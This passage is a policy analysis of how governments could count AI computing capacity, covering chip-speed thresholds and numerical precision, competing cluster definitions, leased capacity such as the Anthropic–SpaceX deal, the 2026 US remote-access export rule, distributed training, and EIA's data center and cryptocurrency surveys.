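Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 3,958 trillion at 8-bit. Both figures assume sparsity, and the speeds without it are half as high, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ and 1.98 × 10¹⁵. The threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s is therefore equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 51,000 at 8-bit.

The 2023 order allowed other readings. A company that used the 8-bit figure from the data sheet would have reached the threshold with about 25,000 H100s. One that used the 16-bit speed without sparsity and counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation would have needed 202,000. The proposed rule specified how to treat sparsity and multiply-accumulates, which cut the range from a factor of eight to a factor of two. It still did not specify the precision, so the hypothetical 100 MW site from the first section, with 71,000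 H100s, would be over the threshold at 8 bits and under it at 16.

Newer chips widen the range again because they also calculate with 4-bit numbers. The table uses Nvidia's figures without sparsity for the Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in its GB300 systems. Site power is twice the chips' rated power, as before, and a Blackwell Ultra is rated at 1,400 watts.

| Chip and precision | Peak OP/s per chip | Chips needed for 10²⁰ OP/s | Site power |
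|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 101,000 | 141 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 51,000 | 71 MW |
| Blackwell Ultra, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40,000 | 112 MW |
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20,000 | 56 MW |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 15 × 10¹⁵ | 6,700 | 19 MW |

Whether the 4-bit row applies depends on how BIS interprets "for AI training". Developers long used 4-bit numbers only to run finished models, but Nvidia researchers have since published a way to do much of the training in them. If BIS counted that as training, a site with 6,700 chips would have to report. Otherwise, a site with 39,000 of the same chips might not have to.

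A legal definition can avoid OP/s by naming a reference chip. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted an export rule, since leaked, that sorted purchases by size. Its lowest tier reportedly covered fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs or chips of equivalent capacity, according to Fudan University. The department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A reference chip is easier for a purchasing manager to understand than OP/s, but someone still has to decide which numerical precision to use when comparing other chips with it.

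The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could complete such a run in 100 days but would fall below the hardware threshold at either precision, so a company could have trained a reportable model without having a reportable cluster.

### China's totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals of computing power that include AI hardware, and its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), prepares its own estimates. For the end of 2024 the ministry reported 280 EFLOPS, or 280 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. About 90 EFLOPS of that was "intelligent" computing power, which roughly means AI accelerators. The rest came mainly from ordinary servers, along with some supercomputers, so using the full total as a measure of AI capacity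 would overstate it about threefold.

Numerical precision matters even more. China's totals traditionally use 32-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. Supplying all 90 EFLOPS would therefore take 1.3 million H100s. A reader who assumed 16-bit operations, as is usual for AI chips, would calculate 91,000.

By the middle of 2025 the ministry's figure for intelligent computing power was 788 EFLOPS, nearly nine times the figure six months earlier. At the pace Epoch AI estimates for the world, it would have grown to about 1.8 times its earlier level over the same period. Most of the increase probably came from a switch to measuring capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, so comparing the two figures directly would overstate how much capacity was built.

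Scope can also change the total. For 2022, the Chinese research institute CAICT reported 302 EFLOPS and China's industry ministry reported 180. CAICT estimated the stock of computing equipment from several years of server shipments, while the ministry counted only data centers in use. In October 2023 the ministry and five other government bodies called for more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, which gave local officials and companies reporting their progress some reason to count generously.

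These totals stay the same however the chips are grouped into clusters. A reporting rule with a threshold has to define a cluster, because the grouping determines who has to file.

### Four definitions and four sites

The 2023 order defined a cluster by location and network speed, and the 2024 draft used network speed alone. An agency could also group machines that share power and cooling, or machines that one company controls. The four cases below are invented and contain only H100s. I use a threshold of 101,000 chips, calculated at 16-bit precision.

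- **Campus.** One operator has four neighboring buildings with 30,000 chips each. Fast cables join them, and they share an electrical substation, but each has its own cooling plant.
- **Linked sites.** One operator has two sites 200 kilometers apart with 60,000 chips each. A fiber link of 800 Gbit/s joins them.
- **Tenants.** One building holds 120,000 chips. The operator rents 40,000 to each of three AI companies and sets the network switches so that data can't pass between them.
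- **Near the line.** A single building holds exactly 100,000 chips, and the operator uses all of them.

The table gives the size of the largest cluster under each definition.

| Basis of the definition | Campus | Linked sites | Tenants | Near the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 120,000 or 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Network speed | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 or 40,000 | 100,000 |
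| Shared power and cooling | 120,000 or 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Common control | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 or 40,000 | 100,000 |

Judged by location, the campus could count as one cluster or four, because "a single datacenter" could mean the whole property or one building. Under the 2023 order, the operator could have concluded in good faith that it had four clusters of 30,000 and did not have to report any of them. EIA's rule for power plants would remove the ambiguity. Shared power and cooling is a worse test here, because counting by substation gives one cluster and counting by cooling plant gives four.

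Under the 2023 order, the linked sites are two clusters below the reporting threshold. Under the 2024 draft, they are one cluster above it, assuming that long-distance fiber counts as data center networking. Yet if each chip has its own 400 Gbit/s port, the ports at one site can carry 24 million Gbit/s in total, 30,000 times the capacity of the fiber between the sites. Whether two such sites can usefully train one model depends on the training method, and a limit of 300 Gbit/s doesn't identify which pairs can. Large cloud companies connect their data centers with much faster links than that, so on a literal reading all of one company's sites might form a single cluster.

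A definition based on common control would also count the two sites as one cluster, even with no cable between them. A company with ten isolated sites of 12,000 chips each would then have a "cluster" of 120,000 chips that could never work on one job. A regulator may well want to know the company's total, but calling it a cluster would confuse anyone planning a power line.

The building with tenants is one cluster if clusters are defined by location or power. If they are defined by network speed, the answer depends on whether "connected" refers to the cables or to the switch settings, which the operator can change in an afternoon. If they are defined by control, the operator has 120,000 chips and each tenant has 40,000. Cables are the better basis for counting hardware because they change less often than the settings. A regulator that wants to know who could train a large model also needs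 to know how the chips are divided among the tenants.

The site near the threshold shows a measurement problem that no definition can remove. Using the rounded speed of 10¹⁵ OP/s per chip, the operator calculates a total of exactly 10²⁰ OP/s. With Nvidia's more exact figure of 0.9895 × 10¹⁵, the total is about one percent lower. If the operator also counts 2,000 spare chips in a storeroom, the site is over the threshold. The same building with the same equipment could therefore appear in the government's figures or be missing from them, and if it were missing, the agency would have no return from which to work out why.

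### One low line and grouping afterwards

An agency can avoid most of these problems by asking for a report from every site above a small size and grouping the sites itself. The table describes a hypothetical country with a million H100s.

| Sites | Chips at each site | Total chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 150,000 |
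| 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

With a reporting threshold of 101,000 chips, two sites report, and their reports cover 30 percent of the country's capacity. If operators use 8-bit figures, the threshold falls to 51,000 chips, seven sites report and coverage is 60 percent. With a threshold of 1,000 chips, 127 sites report and coverage is 95 percent. A 1,000-chip site needs about 1.4 MW, close to EIA's 1 MW cutoff for power plants. If a mix-up over precision halved this threshold to 500 chips, coverage would not change. If it doubled the threshold to 2,000, coverage would fall to 80 percent, a 15-point drop compared with the 30-point difference under the high threshold.

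The low line also makes growth easier to measure. Suppose every site doubles its number of chips. The true total rises from one million to two million. Under the 101,000-chip line, the five sites that had 60,000 chips now have 120,000 and report for the first time, so the reported total quadruples from 300,000 to 1.2 million. Under the 1,000-chip line, the reported total doubles from 950,000 to 1.9 million.

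BIS's plan to update its thresholds as technology advanced would have led to an undercount. Each time BIS raised the thresholds, some companies would have stopped reporting, and the total would have left out their chips even though they were still running.

Each site's return would need the address, the operator, the model and number of chips, and the speed of any links to other sites. It should also name the substation and the companies that use the chips. The agency could then apply the 2023 definition, the 2024 one or a later one to the same returns. If two sites with 60,000 chips each had the same operator and a fast link, the agency would list them as two clusters under one definition and one cluster of 120,000 under the other. It could also recalculate earlier years if it changed the definition.

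Reporting mistakes would also do less damage. If an operator forgot to mention the link, the agency would put the two sites in separate groups but still count all 120,000 chips in the national total. Under a high threshold that depends on network links, the same mistake would leave all of them out of the total.

More companies would have to file. If each return took six hours, 127 sites filing quarterly would spend about 3,050 hours a year, worth about $290,000 at the roughly $96 an hour implied by EIA's estimate for its electricity surveys. BIS expected its own reporting to take at most 15 companies 5,000 hours, though that estimate also covered questions about AI models and safety tests. The work would also fall on different organizations. A university with 1,500 chips would have to file, and the 500 smallest sites would each need to check that they were exempt.

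The agency could reduce the reporting burden by requiring fewer quarterly reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, told the Commerce Department that quarterly reports on AI models and clusters lacked sufficient justification and asked for annual ones. But annual reports from everyone would soon be out of date, because computing capacity doubles every seven months. The agency could instead ask the 27 sites with at least 10,000 chips to file quarterly and the 100 sites with 1,500 chips to file annually. This would reduce the burden to about 1,250 hours and still give the agency quarterly figures for 80 percent of the country's chips.

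A low threshold would also make the rule harder to adopt. US agencies normally have to study a proposed rule's effects on small organizations unless they can certify that it won't significantly affect many of them. BIS could certify this easily in 2024 because only large technology companies came near its thresholds. With a threshold of 1,000 chips, it would first have to find out who owns the 100 smaller sites.

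## Who reports leased and distributed computing capacity

An agency may know who owns a site but not who uses the chips there. Several kinds of company can be involved in training an AI model at one site, and each keeps different records.

| Party | What it supplies | What it can report reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Land, building, power connection | Megawatts and the names of its tenants |
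| Hardware owner | Chips and servers | Model and number of chips bought |
| Cloud operator | Day-to-day running of the machines | Chips installed and working, links to other sites |
| Reseller | Capacity it rents and then rents out again | Names of its customers |
| AI developer | The work the chips do | What it uses the chips for |

One company often has several of these roles. The chain can also be longer than the table shows, since a reseller can rent to another reseller. A landlord has no reason to know which chips its tenant has installed, and a developer that rents through a cloud company may not know which building its work runs in.

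### One lease in two companies' filings

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops the Grok AI models. To Anthropic, SpaceX is the landlord, hardware owner and cloud operator, though SpaceX may itself rent some of what it supplies. Both companies went public that year and had to describe the deal to investors, so outsiders can compare their filings, as *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) does.

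Anthropic's first announcement, on May 6, covered all of the Colossus 1 data center, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX's prospectus of June 12 described about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month. By October 26, when Anthropic filed its own description, the companies had amended the agreements, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity in December.

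Since June, SpaceX's filings have not named Anthropic. They mention a "Customer B", which supplied 34.5 percent of revenue in the third quarter. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic, which is consistent with the roughly $1.68 billion a month that Customer B paid, an amount between the June and October rates. Each description could have been accurate on its date, but an official with only SpaceX's June filing and Anthropic's October one would see prices that differ by a factor of 2.5 and would need to know about the amendment to reconcile them.

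The price would not help much in counting chips either. The June terms work out to about $3,800 per GPU per month. SpaceX also agreed to rent capacity to Google for $920 million a month, which the newsletter Robonomics, in its analysis of the prospectus, *SpaceX*, puts at 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,400 each. Anthropic's $3.1 billion would rent about 800,000 GPUs at the first price and about 370,000 at the second. The difference in price may come from newer chips or from harder bargaining by one side. A contract may not settle the count either, since SpaceX's May filing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes "access to compute capacity" at the two sites.

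Colossus II also has several users. Robonomics estimates that it has 550,000 GPUs, of which Google rents 110,000 and Anthropic about 95,000. That leaves about 345,000 for SpaceX's own models and any other customers. A census return that listed only the owner would attribute all 550,000 GPUs to SpaceX.

The same return would make Anthropic look very small. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but at the end of that period it also held signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but for now most of its capacity belongs to other companies.

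Adding signed leases to a count of working chips would greatly inflate it, and some of those leases may never turn into hardware. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry rights to cancel, and that Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that by September 30, 2027. A census could treat these leases as EIA treats planned generators, listing them separately with an expected start date and the conditions still to be met.

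### Assigning each chip to one user

Suppose company A owns 200,000 chips and leases 80,000 of them to company B, which leases 50,000 of those to company C. The agency asks each company how many chips it has. A truthfully reports 200,000, B 80,000 and C 50,000, and the agency adds them up to 330,000. The total is 130,000 too high because each lease in the chain adds its chips to the count again.

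The agency can avoid this by asking each company how many chips it owns, how many it rents from others and how many it rents to others. A company has the final use of the chips it owns, plus those it rents in, minus those it rents out.

| Company | Owns | Rents in | Rents out | Final use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| B | 0 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| C | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
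| Total | 200,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 | 200,000 |

The final-use column adds up to the number of chips that exist, because each lease is added once and subtracted once. This works only when both parties to a lease are in the census. If C is a foreign company and does not file, the column adds up to 150,000, although 200,000 chips are still in the country and drawing power. The other 50,000 are in effect an export of computing capacity, and the agency should show them on a separate line.

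It is safer to take the physical total from the operators, as EIA does with power plants, and to use the leases only to divide that total among users. A mistake in a lease would then assign some chips to the wrong user but would not change the national total of 200,000.

The agency would also have to define "final use." If C runs a chatbot for a bank on its 50,000 chips, the bank is in a sense the final user. A sensible definition would assign final use to the last company that decides which programs run on the chips. Here that company is C, since the bank's staff only send questions to a finished model.

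### Making both sides report

Under two-sided reporting, the lessor and the lessee each file a record of the same lease, and the agency matches them. Both records need to include a shared contract number, the site, the chip model and count, and the dates the lease starts and can end. With a shared number, the agency could have seen immediately that SpaceX's June terms and Anthropic's October terms described successive versions of one relationship.

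Suppose A reports that it leases 80,000 chips to B, and B reports that it rents 72,000 from A. A may count chips from the day it signed the contract, while B counts them only once they start working. If only A had filed, the agency would have published 80,000 and had no reason to question it. With both reports, it can ask about the 8,000-chip difference and doesn't need to recheck the other 72,000.

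Two-sided returns also help when a company fails to answer. If B ignores the form, the agency still has A's record of 80,000 chips going to B and C's record of 50,000 coming from B. It can subtract to get B's 30,000, provided that B owns no chips and has no other leases. With only one record per lease, the agency could not do this if B was responsible for filing either record.

In the European Union, both parties to a derivatives contract (a bet on or hedge against a future price) have had to report it under a common code since 2014, and data repositories compare the two reports. In 2020 the EU spared small companies this work by making the bank on the other side report for both. An agency counting chips could similarly let cloud operators file for small tenants, but it would then have no second report to compare for those leases.

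A requirement to report leases would also need a minimum size and length, because many cloud customers rent by the hour. A customer that uses 2.2 million GPU-hours in a quarter has used the equivalent of about 1,000 chips running continuously, but those hours may have been spread across many machines. The agency could require a separate record for each lease of at least 1,000 chips lasting a month or longer. The operator would report all smaller or shorter rentals as a single total, so that their capacity is counted without naming the users.

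Leases can change hands much faster than chips do. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have first periods that end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers. If it did, hundreds of thousands of chips would get a new user without being moved, and an annual return on who uses them would be wrong for months. Quarterly lease records would correct most of that error.

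Two companies' records of a lease can agree and still be wrong, because both may have copied the number from the same contract, whether or not the chips ever arrived. Companies that want to hide a lease can also both leave it out. Comparing records can reveal disagreements about reported leases, but only chip-by-chip accounting could find chips that neither company reported.

### Capacity in a country and capacity its companies control

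Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale, a British cloud company, gave Spring (SG) Pte Ltd access to more than 2,000 of these chips at a data center in Norway. Spring is a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A census could therefore list the chips under Norway by location, Britain by operator, Singapore by contract or China by control of the tenant.

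Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for a US stock listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A census that asked only for the tenant's name would have received an accurate but almost useless answer, so it should also ask where the tenant's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

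Economists face the same problem when they measure a country's output. Gross domestic product covers what is produced inside a country, whoever owns the producers, while gross national income covers the income of its residents and companies, including income from abroad. A chip census likewise needs a total by location and a total by operator. Suppose a country hosts 1 million chips, of which foreign companies operate 300,000, and its own companies operate another 400,000 abroad. Its companies then operate 1.1 million chips. Both totals include the 700,000 chips that domestic companies operate at home, so adding them would count those chips twice.

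Grid planners need the total for computing capacity inside the country. Export control officers and overseers of AI developers also need the total for the country's own companies, wherever they operate, because a government has some power over its companies abroad. Lawyers call a state's authority over what happens on its soil the territorial principle, and its authority over its citizens and companies abroad the nationality principle.

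*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how widely the second principle applies. The researchers searched for data center projects in 193 countries in 2024 and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each country, then read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it found. From these sources they recorded up to 26 facts about each project, copying nothing from the AI's own summaries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or sold cloud services from it.

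Chip counts were public for few projects, so Richardson and colleagues weighted the projects by reported investment, which totaled $360 billion. US companies ran 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, the US shares were 27 and 56 percent. Chinese companies ran 8 percent of the projects, with 5 percent of the investment. Projects run by companies from the host country accounted for 11 percent of the investment, although many governments had promoted these projects as a route to digital independence.

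The largest gap is that 36 percent of the investment, and 53 percent of the projects, had no identified operator. The US share of investment could therefore be almost anywhere between 48 percent, if none of those operators are American, and 84 percent, if all of them are. Among investment with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. One compulsory question about who operates each site would narrow the range more than any amount of further searching.

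The set of projects has other limits. It includes planned as well as working sites, and 12 percent of the projects had run into delays, cancellations or similar trouble. Investment figures also include land and construction, which cost different amounts in different places. Some governments underreport their computing projects, and Richardson and colleagues think their own figures for China are probably too low. They call the collection a sample and warn against reading it as a census.

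One estimate is that the US government could claim some legal authority over 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. The calculation adds the 54 percent estimated to be in the United States to 48 percent of the rest. The result is a rough guide at best, because the 54 percent comes from a Synergy Research Group release about hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies, while the 48 percent comes from investment in a much more mixed group. Using the alternative figure of 84 percent in place of 48 percent would raise the total to 93 percent.

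An operator's nationality also does not show who its customers are. Under Richardson and colleagues' method, Nscale's site in Norway would count as a project with a British operator, and ByteDance would not appear in the operator figures. A new American rule addresses this gap between operator and user.

### The US rule on remote access

For years a company that could not legally buy an American chip could legally rent one. In 2009 the US government decided that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. BIS narrowed the exception with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence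 Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Renting out chips does not in itself require a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications case by case. If a data center that bought its chips for other customers later begins to serve a Chinese company on that scale, its owner or operator needs a license at that point, according to BIS's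 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision, so the limit avoids the ambiguity of the 2023 and 2024 thresholds. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which at 16-bit precision is 1/133 of the 10²⁰ OP/s in those thresholds. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, total 72 million TPP, six times the limit.

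BIS counts chips at one site or across "linked data centers", which it describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole. This third definition of a cluster sets no minimum network speed. An operator with five unconnected sites could apparently rent 700 H100s at each to the same Chinese customer, 3,500 in total, and stay under the limit at every site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS would count their chips together, and suggests they comment on the threshold before January 19, 2027.

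Providers must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in the restricted countries. Those already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show people. A provider to ByteDance might qualify for the exemption if the chips only select TikTok videos, but it would need to know how ByteDance uses the chips.

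Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The useful sources for a census are the license applications, the reports on shipments to American companies in those five countries, and the ownership records that providers must keep on their customers. The ownership records may be the most valuable because they identify the parent company of a tenant like Spring, but BIS sees them only if it asks for them or the provider applies for a license.

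The records cover only part of the world's stock. A provider has nothing to apply for if it has no customers from the restricted countries, or if its Chinese customers rent fewer than 760 H100s. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas would normally leave no record under the rule either, because it never crosses a border. The licenses are also for regulatory use, so companies have a reason to describe customers and uses favorably when they know their answers could lose them a license. They would have much less reason to do so in a statistical survey.

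### Training one model at distant sites

Both the export rule and the earlier cluster definitions assume that machines at different sites need a good connection to work as a single cluster. AI developers have been finding ways to rely less on that connection.

In ordinary training, different chips work on different batches of text. After each step, they average the changes to the model computed from each batch, which keeps every copy identical. The data each site must send is about as large as the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) at 16 bits each is 16,000 gigabits. An 800 Gbit/s link, like the one between the two hypothetical sites 200 kilometers apart, takes 20 seconds to carry that. If a step takes 20 seconds to compute and the chips wait for the exchange, they are idle half the time.

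The main remedy is to exchange less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a widely used version called DiLoCo in 2023, in which the copies synchronized once every 500 steps. The table shows how much time the chips in the invented example would lose.

| Link between sites | Time lost, exchange every step | Time lost, exchange every 100 steps |
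|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s | 50% | 1% |
| 80 Gbit/s | 91% | 9% |
| 8 Gbit/s | 99% | 50% |

Developers can also compress what they send, for example by leaving out the smallest changes and rounding the others. Compressing a hundredfold would cut the loss on the 8 Gbit/s link from 50 percent to 1 percent. That link is far slower than the 100 and 300 Gbit/s in the two US cluster definitions.

In addition to idle time, distributed training may require more computation to reach the same quality. Copies of the model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them does not fully correct this. The extra computation generally grows with the number of copies and the time between exchanges.

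Experiments in training a model across distant sites have so far been small. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time, or 96 percent when all the servers were in the United States. In spring 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, with a method that lets sites continue without waiting for a slow one.

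Covenant-72B, also from spring 2026, is larger, at 72 billion parameters. About 20 participants trained it over the internet on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and their chips were computing about 94 percent of the time. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/200 of the 2023 order's 10²⁶ threshold for models.

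Companies with fast private links have gone further. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in more than one data center at once. But *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceX then rented Colossus 1 out. The company is well funded and still failed, though the mismatched chips may have mattered as much as the distance.

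### How much this weakens a count by cluster

Those who see a serious problem can argue that if 20 strangers can train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, a company with a dozen sites and dedicated fiber can presumably do much more. The company might rent each site from a different operator, and each operator would see a customer with a modest number of chips. A list of clusters above some size would not include any of these sites.

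Modern training also includes a lot of work that needs little communication between chips. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Chips anywhere can produce the attempts and send back little more than text, although they need regular copies of the updated model. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, with help from scattered computers. The more of a developer's computation goes into such work, the less the size of its biggest cluster reveals about its training capacity.

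The opposing view is that developers still have good reasons to keep their chips at one site. A developer with 100,000 chips in one place avoids slow links between sites and can repair all its machines there, while one that splits them across 50 sites must pay for security, staff and power connections at each. Nobody has published results from a training run near the frontier over ordinary internet links, and a method that works for a model with 12 billion parameters may fail for one with trillions. If large companies keep building large sites, a list of the largest clusters will still include most of the capacity that matters.

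Both views can be right, because they concern different uses of the list. Distributed training is a serious problem for a rule that applies only to clusters above a high threshold, because a developer can stay below the threshold by spreading the work across smaller clusters. It has little effect on a national total, because a chip is in the same building and on the same operator's return whether it works alone or with chips 1,000 kilometers away.

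A low reporting threshold makes it expensive, though not impossible, to avoid reporting by spreading a run across sites. The run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days needs 29,000 H100s, or about 36,000 if spreading it out wasted a fifth of the computation. Keeping every site below a threshold of 1,000 chips would then take at least 37 sites. Doing this just to avoid paperwork would make little sense, but a company that wanted to hide a large run, or a foreign government acting through several tenants, might think it worth the trouble.

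The agency could close most of this gap by applying the 1,000-chip threshold to companies as well as sites. Any company that, together with its parent and subsidiaries, owns, operates or rents at least 1,000 chips would have to list all of its sites and leases, however small. The developer with 37 sites would then have to report 36,000 chips or lie, and two-sided reporting would make a lie harder to sustain wherever it rented from a large operator. The rule would not catch 37 companies that appear unrelated, each renting 970 chips, unless the agency could trace them to the same owner.

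## Surveys of data centers and the operators who did not answer

A rule requiring every company with 1,000 chips to list its sites and leases produces a count only if the companies answer. Operators of large computing sites have a poor record of answering. EIA has tried three times to survey them but has not yet published official statistics from any attempt. The European Union has made such reports compulsory, and in November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey.

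### Nine answers from fifty buildings

Every few years the Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys the energy use of American commercial buildings. During the 2018 round it tested whether it could publish separate figures for data centers, as it does for offices or hospitals. It focused on buildings of more than 50,000 square feet, which were the most likely to be used entirely as data centers. According to the Congressional Research Service, EIA surveyed 50 facilities and received nine responses. The rest did not reply, sent incomplete answers or turned out not to meet the criteria for a data center.

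Buildings that are not data centers are errors in the frame, and the agency should delete them from the list. Data centers whose operators ignore the form are cases of nonresponse and have to stay on the list, because they still use electricity and contain chips. If ten of the 50 buildings had been listed by mistake, the response rate would have been nine out of 40, or 22.5 percent, instead of 18 percent. Either way, nine buildings are too few to represent an industry.

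In *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), EIA concluded that it needed both a high-quality frame (the list of facilities to survey) and the industry's cooperation before it could publish valid statistics on data centers. A better frame can be bought, since real estate firms such as Cushman & Wakefield and Baxtel already keep lists of data centers, but cooperation is harder to buy.

One alternative is to make answering compulsory. In the same 2018 round, EIA sent a mandatory form to the utilities that supplied the surveyed buildings, and it reports that more than 90 percent of them responded for both electricity and natural gas. The law is probably not the only reason this rate was so much higher than nine out of 50. Utilities have a billing record for every customer and staff who fill in EIA forms all year, while a data center operator may not have the answer ready or anyone whose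 job is to give it.

### The cryptocurrency survey of 2024

In January 2024, EIA made reporting mandatory for computing sites for the first time, ordering 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report on about 150 facilities every month from February to July (Dietrich, 2024, *US mandates crypto energy reporting*). Cryptocurrency miners run warehouses full of specialized machines that repeat one calculation, a hash, in the hope of earning new coins. EIA had estimated from models that miners used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of US electricity, and it issued the order because that range was too wide for planning.

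The companies had to report their electricity consumption, their average and maximum demand, and the names of their suppliers. They also had to report the number of mining machines at each site and the combined hash rate, the mining equivalent of OP/s. This is the closest EIA has come to a census of computing hardware.

An agency that asks for the number of machines, their total speed and their power draw can check the answers against each other. A typical mining machine of a few years ago performed about 100 trillion hashes per second and drew about 3 kilowatts, so a site with 10,000 of them should report about 10¹⁸ hashes per second and 30 MW. If it reported an average load of 15 MW, either half the machines were off or the machine count was out of date, and EIA could call to find out which. The same check would work for accelerators.

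The survey lasted 35 days. On February 22 a Texas trade association and a Bitcoin mining company sued, and the next day a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order. By March 1 the parties had filed an agreement under which EIA stopped collecting data and promised to destroy any it had received.

The lawsuit mainly challenged how EIA had obtained permission for its survey. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies must get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The agency first invites public comments for 60 days and then for at least 30 more, after which OMB has up to 30 days to decide. An agency can skip most of this in an emergency. EIA had argued that rising Bitcoin prices would draw in more miners, that no new power supply was on the way and that it had no data to judge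 the danger. The plaintiffs answered that this was not an emergency under the act. They also alleged that EIA had underestimated the work of answering the survey and had not consulted the public on how to reduce it.

In granting the order, the judge noted three harms that the plaintiffs alleged: penalties for not answering, the cost of answering and the disclosure of proprietary information. The case ended before any court ruled on whether EIA may demand such data from miners, so the lesson for a census is limited to procedure. EIA lost the whole survey because it tried to save time by avoiding the normal procedure, which takes at least 90 to 120 days and usually much longer.

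After the settlement, EIA said it would seek permission for a three-year collection through the normal procedure. Dietrich, of the data center consultancy Uptime Institute, expected the agency to also propose compulsory reporting for ordinary data centers before the end of 2024. The agency did not do so until November 2026.

### What EIA can compel

Section 13(b) of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 allows EIA to require reports from companies that supply energy and from major energy users. Major users can be required to report their consumption and relevant facts about their facilities. Most of the forms described in EIA's *Survey Forms* are mandatory under this section.

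Some of those forms already go to energy users. Every factory, institution or commercial site that burns more than 1,000 short tons of coal a year must report to EIA each quarter. That much coal would generate roughly 2,000 megawatt-hours in a power plant. A data center that draws 1 MW all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, more than four times as much, so it would be odd to regard only the coal user as a major consumer.

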